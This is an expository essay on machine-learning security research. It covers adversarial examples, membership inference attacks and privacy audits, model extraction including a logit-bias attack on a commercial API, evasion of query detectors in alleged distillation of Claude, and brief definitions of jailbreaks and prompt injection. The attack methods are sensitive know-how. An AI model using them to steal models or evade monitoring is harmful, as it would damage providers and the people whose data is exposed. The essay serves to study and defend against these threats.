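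The slowdown could mean that researchers are near a technical limit, that further gains require too many resources, or that researchers have moved on to other problems. The ranking alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. In each case, another defence of the same kind is likely to add little.

### What real attackers do

A mature threat model should also resemble what attackers do, and the standard problem resembles it poorly. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that people who attack real systems mostly use simple tactics and guesswork. In a case study of web pages that had confused a security company's phishing detector, they report a lack of evidence that the attackers had used adversarial examples.

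A model is usually one part of a larger system. Facebook, for example, uses several kinds of machine learning to stop spam. A spammer may not learn whether, when or why the system acted on a post, which makes it hard to find a successful change by trial and error. The head of AI at Sophos, a security company, told researchers that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature, not calculating an adversarial example. He also asked why his company should prioritise adversarial examples when its detectors already missed many attacks that were more common.

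Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against such attacks, published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 89% tested only neural networks, 63% were about computer vision, and 80% used benchmark data. These tendencies appeared in both attack and defence papers.

This evidence doesn't show that adversarial examples are harmless. In the surveys that Apruzzese and colleagues cite, many developers had never thought about the security of their models, so they might not notice an attack. Attackers could also turn to adversarial examples once easier methods stop working or someone builds a convenient tool.

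In their 2025 conference paper *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris examine eight attacks that people had described as real-world cases. In the most expensive, criminals obtained $77 million by fooling facial recognition at a Chinese government tax office with stolen photographs and deepfakes, without needing to make invisible changes to pixels. Raff and colleagues suggest registering people in person and giving each one a cryptographic key, which would have helped more than a robust model.

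Another case is a printed patch that someone can wear on a hat to defeat facial recognition. It works less well on systems it wasn't designed to attack, and it is large and strange-looking, which is a drawback for someone trying to avoid attention.

Cylance, an antivirus product that people could install at home, provides the best case for a robust model. Researchers reverse-engineered the product, found text that made it more likely to classify files as safe, and added that text to malicious files, which it then classified as harmless. Because anyone could study the model on their own computer, Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies. But the researchers added as much text as they needed, so a defence against tiny changes would not have stopped the attack.

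Eight cases are too few to estimate how common such attacks are, and the list can't include successful attacks that nobody noticed. Raff and colleagues also propose a test of whether a robust model is worthwhile. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the loss in ordinary accuracy should be no more than A × p, where A is the undefended model's accuracy and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. If the undefended model has 95% accuracy and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model would need an ordinary accuracy of at least 94.05%.

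That rule assumes that a robust model stops attacks as reliably as it classifies ordinary inputs. The RobustBench figures allow a more realistic calculation. Suppose an undefended model labels 95% of ordinary images and none of the attacked ones correctly. The expected accuracies are

undefended: 0.95 × (1 − p)

robust: 0.9368 × (1 − p) + 0.7371 × p

The robust model is better if attacks make up more than about 1.8% of inputs. If a mistake on an attacked image is ten times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to about 0.18%. If all mistakes count equally but the robust model is compared with a newer undefended model that gets 99% of ordinary images right, the threshold rises to 6.7%. A bank might well face enough attacks to justify robust training, while an app that sorts holiday photographs almost certainly wouldn't. The calculation leaves out the cost of training and assumes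 that attackers stay within the 8/255 limit, both of which favour the robust model.

### Whether to move effort to defence

The case for shifting effort to defence applies only partly to adversarial examples. Researchers understand the standard problem well enough that existing tools could break thirteen very different defences, so another attack on an undefended image classifier would teach them almost nothing. They know much less about attacks on complete systems, and a paper that measured the resources an attacker needs to get past a working fraud detector could still be valuable.

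The weakest premise is that another defence paper would protect people more than another attack paper. There are already many defence papers on the standard problem, the best robust accuracy has barely improved since 2023, and few organisations face attackers who would stay within the problem's limits. Another defence may still be worth more than another attack on an undefended model, but only because such an attack is worth very little.

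The idea that attack researchers could do good work on defence is more plausible for adversarial examples than in general. Mądry helped to develop adversarial training and to break the thirteen defences. Carlini and Tramèr, who also worked on those attacks, co-wrote a 2022 paper on certified robustness. All three are leading researchers, so their success doesn't show that most people who write attack papers could do the same.

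Researchers who move to defence can work on something other than the standard problem. Raff and colleagues recommend protections outside the model, such as checking who sends inputs, auditing a random sample of predictions, and retraining often enough that an attack soon stops working. They found little academic research on this kind of protection. They also argue that the standard problem deserves study for what it reveals about how models learn, even if it does little for security. On that view, reviewers should judge an attack or a defence by what it explains, and a one-point gain on RobustBench would not be enough by itself.

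## Membership inference

Differential privacy provably limits membership inference by any attacker, whatever the attacker knows. It also reduces the model's accuracy, so researchers keep proposing defences that reduce it less but have no proof. Evaluating those defences requires good attacks and careful measurement, and both have often been missing.

### From a threshold to a likelihood ratio

Researchers usually define membership inference as a game. Someone trains a model on a random sample of records, then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a new one from the same source. The attacker may query the model and must say whether the record was in the training set.

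Training lowers a model's loss on the records in its training set, so the simplest attack labels a record a member if its loss is below a fixed threshold. Shokri and colleagues instead used a second model, which learned to recognise members from the outputs of shadow models. Neither attack accounts for how difficult each record is. Any good model gives high confidence on a typical picture of a horse, whether or not it trained on that picture, while a picture of a boat on land may get high confidence only from models that trained on it.

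Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, built an attack around this difference and called it LiRA, for "likelihood ratio attack". For each record, the attacker does the following:

1. Train many shadow models on random samples of similar data, half of them with the record and half without.
2. Note each shadow model's confidence p in the record's correct label, and convert it to φ = ln(p / (1 − p)). The converted values roughly follow a bell curve, which raw confidences don't.
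3. Fit one bell curve to the models that trained on the record, with mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in, and another to those that didn't, with μ_out and σ_out.
4. Query the target model, calculate φ, and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out²)

The attacker classifies a record as a member if Λ exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose the target model gives a record's correct label 98% confidence, so φ is about 3.9. If φ averages 4 in shadow models trained with the record and 1 in those trained without it, and both standard deviations are 1, Λ is about 65, which is strong evidence that the record was in the training set. If the averages are instead 4.2 and 4, Λ is about 0.96, so the same 98% confidence provides almost no evidence either way.

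By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false-alarm rate can beat a threshold on the true likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates that ratio, because it reduces the model to one number and assumes normal distributions. It also takes fairly little compute for small models. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10 at six minutes each, or about 26 hours in total, and reused them for every record.

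### False alarms

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that an attack correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. Early papers mostly reported overall accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members, which can make a useless attack look dangerous.

The loss attack classified about 60% of images correctly on a CIFAR-10 model. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where membership should have been clearest, it was correct only 48% of the time. It correctly identified all of the 1% with the highest loss as non-members, but that reveals little about anyone in the training set.

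Suppose an insurer wants to know which of 10,000 people were among the 100 patients in a hospital's training set. An attack with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40% flags 60 patients and 3,960 other people, so fewer than 2% of the people it flags are patients. An attack with a TPR of 8.4% and an FPR of 0.1% flags about eight patients and ten others. It misses most of the patients, but it threatens the privacy of those it flags because nearly half of its flags are correct.

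These last two rates are LiRA's results on CIFAR-10. Carlini and colleagues found that Shokri and colleagues' attack had a TPR of only 0.3% at the same FPR, although its overall accuracy was 59.6%, not far below LiRA's 63.8%. An attack from 2019 that adjusted for each record's difficulty had a TPR of 1.7%, well above the TPRs of two newer attacks, but its overall accuracy was lower than theirs. Ranking these three attacks by accuracy would therefore have put the best one at this FPR last.

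### The bound from differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change the result of training. A training method M satisfies it, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come from randomness in the training itself. To see what this means for membership inference, let S be all the models that would lead an attacker to say that a certain patient is a member. If D contains the patient and D′ doesn't, the probability on the left is the attack's TPR for that patient and the one on the right is its FPR. Therefore

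TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

Nothing in this argument depends on how the attack works. It also holds for each record separately, including the most exposed one.

In practice δ should be close to zero. With an FPR of 0.1%, ε = 1 then limits the TPR to about 0.27%, and ε = 4 limits it to about 5.5%. At ε = 8 the formula gives 298%, which is no limit, and applying the definition with D and D′ swapped only lowers this to 99.97%. A guarantee with ε = 8 still restricts attackers who tolerate very few false alarms, since at an FPR of 0.001% the TPR can't exceed about 3%.

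DP-SGD is the usual way to train a model with a differential privacy guarantee. At each training step, it calculates a separate gradient for every record in the batch, shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit, adds random noise to their sum, and uses the result to update the model. The limit keeps any one record from having a large effect, and the noise hides the effect that remains.

The noise also makes the model less accurate. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) reported that, for complex tasks, settings that reduced accuracy only slightly gave little effective privacy, while settings with strong privacy produced useless models. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) reported a similar problem. DP-SGD exceeded 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 only with ε above 10^8, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. Highly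 accurate models could not achieve even ε = 8, and some companies and agencies have settled for guarantees as weak as ε = 50.

Those figures apply when every training record needs protection. Where suitable public images exist, a hospital can train a model on them first and use DP-SGD only when it adds its patients' records, so the model loses less accuracy.

### Attacks as audits

The same inequality lets people use attacks to check a guarantee. Rearranged, it becomes

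ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

Suppose a programmer claims ε = 1, but an attack on one planted record reaches a TPR of 20% at an FPR of 0.1%. Unless the result is due to chance, the true ε must be at least ln 200, or about 5.3, and the proof or the program contains a mistake. Auditors call planted records canaries and choose ones that a model is especially likely to memorise, because the guarantee has to hold for the worst case.

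An audit gives only a lower bound on ε, so it can't confirm a privacy guarantee. A weak attack gives a low bound even when privacy is poor. Audits can also require a lot of computation, since measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% for a single canary takes thousands of trained models. Newer methods plant many canaries at once and can use a single training run. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) cites recent work on how much a single run can reveal at most.

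Many audits don't involve differential privacy. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2021 that running a membership inference attack on the finished model was by far the most common way to audit its privacy, because it requires no change to the training. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio between a model's loss on new data and its loss on training data. Calculating this ratio takes even less work, because a developer doesn't need to run an attack. But the ratio describes the data as a whole, so it could look reassuring while a few records are badly exposed.

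### Defences without a proof

Aerni and colleagues show how an average over all records can hide the exposure of one. They imagine a "defence" that reveals whether one particular person is in the training set and nothing about anyone else. On a collection of 50,000 records, no attack's TPR can exceed its FPR by more than 0.002 percentage points, so the defence passes the usual test even though it completely exposes that person.

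Real models behave similarly, but less extremely. The researchers used 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 to measure each image's risk separately. At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA's TPR was about 4% across all images but 99.9% for the most exposed image. The most exposed images were mislabelled or showed something ambiguous or unusual, such as an aeroplane without wings. In a hospital's data, the equivalent might be a patient with a rare combination of illnesses.

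Training 20,000 models for every test is impractical, so Aerni and colleagues used 500 canaries and 64 models. For ordinary training, images with random incorrect labels made good canaries. Five hundred images of boats on land would not have worked, because the model would have learned that boats can be on land and would not have needed to memorise each image.

They then tested five defences, four of them from peer-reviewed papers. One replaced the model's confidences with random numbers ranked in the same order. This repeats the mistake in Goodfellow and Papernot's thought experiment, because an attacker can work from the labels alone. Another trained the final model only on synthetic images. Some researchers had argued that such methods were private because the synthetic images didn't look like the real ones.

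All five defences leaked far more than the standard tests had suggested, typically about ten times more, when attacks were adapted to each defence and aimed at the canaries. DP-SGD leaked less than any of them at similar accuracy, even with so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless. Three of the five had been claimed to beat DP-SGD, but those comparisons used weak DP-SGD models that were at most 80% accurate. The study covers only CIFAR-10, and the ranking might differ on other data, but one dataset is enough to show that the standard tests can badly underestimate leakage.

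### Language models and classifiers that ignore them

Many attack papers on large language models didn't measure membership inference at all, because their members and non-members also differed by date. Training LiRA's shadow models takes far too much compute at that scale, and developers rarely publish a random set of texts they left out of training. Researchers therefore built test sets after a model's release, taking members from sources the developers had probably used and non-members from texts in the same sources that were written after the model's training data ended.

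WikiMIA, a popular test set for membership inference, takes its members from Wikipedia pages on events before 2017 and its non-members from pages on events after the start of 2023. An attack can therefore score well on it by telling old text from new.

In *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested whether word counts alone, without a language model, could distinguish texts labelled as training data (members) from other texts (non-members). They trained a simple classifier on 80% of the texts and tested it on the rest. They report results as AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5. On WikiMIA, the classifier scored 0.99, mostly from mentions of years, while the attack published with the data had scored 0.74 on a language model. On BookMIA, a test set of book excerpts,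 the classifier scored 0.94, with help from words like "didn't", compared with 0.88 for the attack.

The researchers' classifier did better than random guessing on every such test set they could obtain, and at least ten new attacks had relied on data of this kind. One of the flawed sets came from an earlier paper by four of them. They had tried to prevent the problem by matching the books' original publication dates, but the standard text that Project Gutenberg adds to its books had changed over the years.

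Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, reached the same conclusion independently, in a preprint released the same week. They beat the best published result on all eight test sets they examined, without looking at any model:

| Test set | FPR | Best published attack, TPR | Without any model, TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
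| Project Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one later month | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (captioned images) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |

For the first arXiv set, guessing "member" whenever a paper cited nothing from 2022 or later produced no false positives. Even papers one month apart differed noticeably. Those from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a marker for a particular conference.

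These results show only that the tests couldn't determine whether the attacks work. Meeus and colleagues therefore ran eleven attacks and variants on Pythia, an open language model whose developers had set aside a random part of the data. AUCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.54, and the newer attacks did no better than the older ones they were supposed to improve on.

Part of the reason may be that the distinction between members and non-members is blurry for text from the web. For Pythia's training data, members and non-members from Wikipedia shared an average of 32.5% of their seven-word sequences. Rando and colleagues point out that a model can learn much of the plot of *Harry Potter* from reviews and encyclopedias without being trained on the book.

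Membership inference works better on text that is repeated more often in the training data. Meeus and colleagues also used a model whose training data contained artificial passages that some of them had planted. The best attack had an AUC of 0.54 for passages that appeared 10 times and 0.70 for those that appeared 1,000 times. The passages were deliberately unusual, so ordinary text would probably be less vulnerable to the attack.

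The error also affected research on defences. Other researchers had used the flawed test sets to judge whether watermarks protect privacy and whether a model had forgotten data that its developers tried to remove.

### Better tests since 2025

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA, which takes a lot of compute, on language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained the shadow models on more than 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. This is better evidence than a dozen attacks on WikiMIA, though AUC is an average, so a few texts could still be very exposed.

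Other studies make a fair comparison with fewer resources. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses copies of open models that the developers saved partway through training. Each copy was trained on the texts that came before that point but not on those that came after, and both groups come from the same distribution. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) tests 15 attacks on members and non-members with similar dates, quality and vocabulary, then repeats the test without that matching to show how much of an attack's score comes from the mismatch.

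*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compares a model with an exact counterpart that was not trained on the documents in question. No real attacker has such a counterpart, so the comparison helps show how much attackers lose by using a rougher one.

Some new attack papers also use more careful methods. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses models fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller collection) for the study, so it is known which texts are members, and it tests every rival attack on the same 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. The privacy risk may also be greatest in fine-tuning, because hospitals and law firms adapt general models to their own confidential documents.

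Most of these methods need access to the training data or control over training, so they can't determine whether a commercial model was trained on a particular novel, the question many of the flawed papers were meant to answer.

### What the field is short of

Membership inference against ordinary classifiers is close to a mature threat. More than four years after its publication, LiRA is still widely regarded as the strongest attack of its kind at very low false-positive rates. A slightly better attack on an undefended model would change few decisions.

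For language models, there were many attack papers, but they added little knowledge. Rewarding defence papers more would not have fixed that. Four of the five defences that Aerni and colleagues tested had passed peer review without a test that could have detected their failure. The field lacked sound measurement. Zhang's count of attack and defence papers can't show this because it excludes surveys and benchmarks, so it would omit both the paper by Meeus and colleagues and *CheckMIABench*.

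There is also a shortage of usable defences, specifically ones that give a proven guarantee with little loss of accuracy. A hospital can already have a proven guarantee if it accepts a less accurate model. The most useful research would reduce that loss, for example by raising the accuracy that DP-SGD can reach on medical images at ε = 1. Such progress is easy to measure, and it doesn't depend on the few people who are good at breaking defences, although someone still has to check the proof and audit the code. Zhang's case for rewarding defence is therefore stronger here than for adversarial examples, as long as the reward goes to guarantees that sacrifice less accuracy and not to more defences that have passed only their designers' own tests.

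## Model extraction

A company that sells access to a model has to show customers the model's outputs, which reveal something about it, while a company that puts a model in a phone app gives users the model itself. The two cases need different defences, and protection is lacking in each for different reasons.

### What an attacker may want to copy

An attacker may want a model's exact parameters, a copy that behaves the same way, or a copy that is equally good at some task. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) calls a copy "high-fidelity" if it gives the same output as the original on every input, and uses "accuracy" for matching the original's performance on a particular kind of data.

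Matching a model's accuracy is much easier than matching its individual predictions. If a model and its copy each label 90% of photographs correctly, they may still disagree on up to 20% of them, because they can make their mistakes on different photographs. Such a copy would be good enough for a competitor who wants to sell a photo app, but someone looking for adversarial examples would prefer one that makes the same mistakes as the original.

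An extracted model can have perfect fidelity without having the original's exact parameters. Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which add up their weighted inputs and output the total, or zero if the total is negative. Doubling everything that goes into such a neuron and halving the weights on its output leaves the network's answers unchanged. Attackers can't distinguish the two versions by querying them, so they try to recover the parameters only up to changes of this kind.

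### From a linear model to a large network

An attacker can solve for a linear model much as for a logistic regression, but without the logarithm. The model has n weights and a constant b, known as the bias:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A linear model with n features computes f(x) = w·x + b. Given an input of all zeros, it returns b. Given an input with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, it returns wᵢ + b, so n + 1 queries reveal the whole model. For example, if a model with two features returns f(0, 0) = 3, f(1, 0) = 5 and f(0, 1) = 2, then b = 3, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The attacker can then calculate that f(4, 2) = 9 without another query.

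Rounding the model's answers to one decimal place leaves an error of up to 0.1 in the attacker's estimate of each weight. But if the model accepts large inputs, the attacker can use 100 instead of 1 and divide the difference between the answers by 100, which cuts the maximum error to 0.001.

Large networks are much harder to extract because their outputs are not a single linear function of the inputs. Researchers have recovered small ReLU networks almost exactly by changing the inputs slightly and measuring how the outputs respond. According to Carlini and colleagues, this doesn't work on commercial language models because the models take tokens as input, which an attacker can't change by a tiny amount, and their outputs have limited precision. The models also contain components that existing attacks can't handle, and are orders of magnitude larger than any network recovered this way.

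### The partial theft of 2024

Carlini and colleagues therefore went after only the last layer. Before choosing the next token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list g of h numbers. The last layer multiplies g by a matrix W to give each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit:

logits = W × g

W has one row per token and h columns. The smallest LLaMA model has 32,000 tokens but an h of only 4,096. Every list of logits is a weighted sum of the same h columns, so once an attacker has collected h lists from different prompts, any further list is a weighted sum of those. The attacker can therefore find h by counting the lists collected before this happens. On Pythia-1.4B, which has an h of 2,048, the attack gave 2,047. The attacker can also recover W from the same lists, apart from an ambiguity like the one with ReLU neurons.

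OpenAI's service didn't show customers the logits. It gave the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they wanted to see more or less often. The researchers added a large bias B to four unlikely tokens, which pushed them into the top five alongside R, the token that was normally the most likely. For each of the four,

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B,

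where z is a token's original logit and y is the log-probability that the service reported. If B is 20 and the service reports −1.4 for the promoted token and −14.4 for R, the difference in logits is −7, so the token is normally about 1,100 times less likely than R. Repeating this for other tokens and prompts produces the lists that the attack needs.

Extracting the last layer cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage, two older OpenAI models. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers found only the hidden dimension, h, at a cost of $200 and $800. They didn't extract the full layer, which they estimated would cost ten times as much. OpenAI had given permission for the tests and confirmed the sizes.

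The researchers warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. According to Carlini, OpenAI's fix was in place before the paper came out. Someone else found the flaw independently and published it a week later, so without the warning it might have become public before it was fixed.

Removing the bias option would be the simplest fix, but some customers use it to control what the model writes. A provider could instead let customers ban tokens without adjusting their logits. It could also forbid combining biases and log-probabilities in one query, but an attacker could still succeed at about ten times the cost.

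Under Zhang's rule, this counts as one attack paper and no defence papers, although it proposed several defences and led two companies to change their products. The fix was quick because the leak came from optional settings that the providers controlled. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of having the last layer stolen and no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers. They left open whether such attacks are more dangerous than distillation (training one model on another's answers). Providers can't stop distillation by changing a few settings, because it uses the same answers that customers pay for.

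### What the defences do

The table sets out the main defences, for models behind a query service and for models on a user's device.

| Defence | What it makes harder | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less detailed outputs | Calculating parameters | Some customers need the details | Training a copy on the remaining answers |
| Limits on queries | Collecting enough answers | Heavy users reach the limit too | Attackers with many accounts |
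| Detection of suspicious queries | Copying unnoticed | Monitoring of customers, and false alarms | Queries that look ordinary |
| Deliberately altered answers | Training an accurate copy | More computation and some wrong answers | Attackers who ask typical questions |
| Watermarks | Denying that a model is a copy | Work to insert and check them | The theft itself |
| Encrypted model files | Taking models from many apps at once | A short delay, and keys to manage | Reading the model from memory while it runs |
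| Protected hardware | Reading the model from memory | Slower answers and difficult setup | Queries and physical measurements |

PRADA, a detector, checks whether a customer's successive queries are distributed like natural ones. In tests it often identified every abnormal set of queries, but later attackers could evade it by querying with ordinary public data.

Two other defences alter the model's answers. Adaptive misinformation gives misleading answers to inputs unlike those the model is meant for, and reduced a copy's accuracy to 14.3% in one published result. Prediction poisoning slightly changes the reported probabilities to misdirect the copy's training. When Nayan, Guo and colleagues reran both defences for *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (2024), each reduced the protected model's own accuracy by less than one percentage point but raised energy use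 from under 1 joule to about 30 joules.

These results come from a test using Knockoff Nets, a standard attack designed without these defences in mind, and Nayan and colleagues warn that an adaptive attacker may get past them. The small average loss could also fall on just a few people. If an app for diagnosing skin cancer used adaptive misinformation, a patient with an unusual-looking tumour might get a deliberately wrong answer.

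Differential privacy hides the effect of individual records, but someone copying a model wants what it learned from all of them, so differential privacy isn't a substitute for defences against extraction. Nayan and colleagues cite tests that left its effect on extraction uncertain.

A watermark helps only after a model has been stolen. For example, an owner can train a model to give odd answers to a few secret inputs, then try those inputs on a suspected copy. *THEMIS* (2025) proposes a way to watermark models that are already in people's apps. The owner still has to find the copy and persuade a court or the public to act on the evidence. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes the legal side as underexplored.

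### Models on users' devices

Many app developers don't use even the simplest protection for their models. Nayan and colleagues collected about 210,000 Android apps containing 16,500 models, about 3,000 of them distinct. An existing tool could read 49% of all the models and 34% of the distinct ones straight from the app files.

Some of these developers may have had nothing to protect. The two percentages imply that each unprotected model appeared in the collection about eight times on average and each protected one about four times. Widely shared models are more likely to be free for anybody to download, so the share of valuable models without protection may be lower than 34%.

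Encryption would have stopped the tool and added little delay. Decrypting a one-megabyte model on a Pixel 6 phone took 0.02 seconds. But the phone has to decrypt the model to use it, and an attacker can then look for it in memory. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), a study of models in mobile apps, reports that two-thirds of the apps with encrypted models that it analysed were vulnerable to unsophisticated analysis. Nayan and colleagues later tried the same approach on ten encrypted models and recovered nothing useful. Some apps wouldn't run the model without a local bank account or a phone number from a particular country. Ten models is a small sample, but the result suggests that encryption makes large-scale theft much harder, even if a determined attacker can still take a particular model.

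Developers can also compile a model into a program that is hard to interpret. According to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), an attack called REDLC can turn one common type of compiled model back into an editable one, with 99% accuracy on 18 well-known models.

Protected hardware keeps a model, or its most sensitive layers, in a part of the device that other software can't read. This part usually has little memory and runs models slowly. ShadowNet keeps some layers there and disguises the rest so that they can run on the faster graphics processor. Nayan and colleagues reproduced its published results on three standard models, but the setup took five laborious steps and they couldn't test it on the models from their apps.

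One group of researchers listed 25 model extraction attacks and 25 defences, and reproduced 8 of the attacks and 16 of the defences. These results don't fit the idea that defence research is generally weaker than attack research, though most of the attacks they couldn't reproduce had no public code. Six of the reproduced defences came from industry, but without those they still reproduced 10 of 19. On models from real apps, only the simplest attack (unpacking the app) and the simplest defence (encrypting the model file) worked.

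### Physical measurements

An attacker near a device can try to infer the model running on it from its power use or electromagnetic signals. For example, a hospital employee could attach a probe to a portable ultrasound machine. In *SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels*, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) find that these attacks are still far from stealing a large network. Most demonstrations of parameter theft recover a single group of nine weights, while modern networks can have millions.

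Small errors also build up from one layer to the next. In a simulation with MobileNet, a small image classifier, the copied parameters needed a correlation of more than 0.9994 with the originals to keep accuracy above 77.8%. The best current attacks reach about 0.9975, which is too low for a working copy.

Some defences against these attacks need new hardware, such as circuits that mix secret values with random ones. Others change only the software, for example by shuffling the order of calculations. Both kinds have drawbacks, including slower answers and larger chips. Few companies would redesign a chip to stop an attack that can't yet copy the models they sell, so the lack of deployed defences may be sensible. That could change, since Horváth and colleagues expect the attacks to be easier on newer chips that store each parameter in only eight bits.

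### Reported copying of Claude

Distillation has already caused a dispute between companies. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its model, Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms.

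Fortune (2026) reported these claims as allegations, and TechInformed noted that none of the three companies had publicly responded when its article appeared. Anthropic competes with them and used its post to argue for restrictions on chip exports. It published totals and examples, but not the records that outsiders would need to check them. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the three companies' models improved.

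If the account is right, the copiers wanted Claude's performance on valuable tasks, especially coding and using software tools, and did not need its parameters. Academic researchers had described this basic method years earlier, along with two ways of avoiding detection. Researchers had used natural-looking queries to get past PRADA, and Carlini and colleagues had warned that a limit on queries would have to cover many accounts at once. In the alleged campaigns, one network ran more than 20,000 accounts and mixed its requests with those of unrelated customers. The three campaigns averaged only about 670 exchanges per account, so a limit of 1,000 per account would not have stopped the average account.

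The academic tests were a less useful guide to the scale and purpose of the copying. Nayan and colleagues report that researchers had tested most attacks on images from standard collections, and give 10,000 queries as an example of an efficient attack. MiniMax allegedly made over 1,300 times as many queries. DeepSeek is also accused of having Claude grade answers so that its own model could learn from the grades, which goes beyond training a copy on the target's outputs.

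Anthropic says it has built classifiers to recognise distillation and tools to detect coordinated accounts. It shares warning signs with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and has tightened identity checks for the types of account that copiers used most. It is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. This resembles prediction poisoning, and searching for patterns across queries resembles PRADA, but Anthropic names no published defence in its post. Anthropic linked the DeepSeek accounts partly through shared payment methods and matching timing, the kind of evidence that banks and online shops use against ordinary fraud.

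### Whether the shortage is one of deployment

For models in apps, the evidence mostly supports the objection that the field needs wider use of existing defences more than it needs new ones. Encryption is fast and well understood, yet about a third of the distinct models had no protection. But some developers lacked a suitable tool. Nayan and colleagues suggest that most available protections are tied to one vendor, and that the few research tools focus on TensorFlow, a software framework that accounted for only about 7% of the models they found.

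Sun and colleagues told 12 large vendors about exposed models and heard back from five. Two had been unaware of the leaks or their impact, a problem that better communication could address. Another two understood the impact but had "no good solution", so they needed better tools. Four replies are too few to show whether poor communication or a lack of tools is the more common problem.

Zhang's reply that private engineering builds no shared knowledge is weak for models in apps. Most defences for these models come from industry, and Nayan and colleagues list all six industry projects in their comparison as open source. Researchers can already study these defences, but developers lack versions that work with their own software.

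Zhang also misreads one piece of evidence for hidden industry defences. Nayan and colleagues were writing only about side channels, such as power use and memory activity, when they said they knew of no industry solutions, but Zhang applies their remark to several kinds of extraction.

The reply is much stronger for distillation. Anthropic doesn't say how many copiers its classifiers miss, how many honest customers they flag, or how long the campaigns ran before it noticed them. Sharing warning signs helps other companies, but it doesn't let independent researchers learn which defences work. Anthropic has good reason to keep some details private, since a copier who knew what the classifiers detect could evade them. It could still publish error rates, or let an outside team try to copy a model through test accounts and report how far it got.

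Better rewards for defence papers would do little to close that gap on their own. A university group can test a detector on public data, but it doesn't have millions of real customer queries with a copier's requests hidden among them. Companies would have to provide access to such queries, while protecting customers' privacy, before outsiders could tell whether a new defence against distillation works better than those already in use.

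## Attacks on language models

Research on a threat can return to an early stage when the systems under attack change. In the illustrative model, such a change made the next attack paper worth more than the next defence paper, as long as the old defences still worked. The arrival of language models could be such a change, because they write free text instead of choosing a label, and many can now send emails, search the web and run programs.

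A jailbreak gets past a language model's safeguards. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in an email, web page or other material that the model reads while working for someone else.

Researchers have already written a great deal about both attacks on language models and defences against them. The four surveys of language model security in Zhang's table cite 156 attack papers and 86 defence papers between them, a ratio of 1.81. But such counts are poor evidence of a shortage of defences, because they vary widely between surveys. Of two 2026 surveys of jailbreaking with almost the same subject, one cites 41 attack papers and 8 defence papers, and the other cites 25 and 31. A systematization of knowledge (SoK) paper on jailbreak guardrails, such as filters, cites 35 and 58.

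When a company releases another chatbot, showing that known jailbreaks work on it seldom reveals a new kind of weakness, as Rando argued in his 2025 essay. But giving a model access to someone's email creates new threats, because an attacker with no direct access to the model can influence it by sending a message, and the model may be able to forward private files. Researchers studying agents (language models that use tools to carry out tasks) therefore had new kinds of weakness to discover.

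### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

In a position paper published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Rando and colleagues argue that language models have made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. They compare these problems with the standard problem for images.

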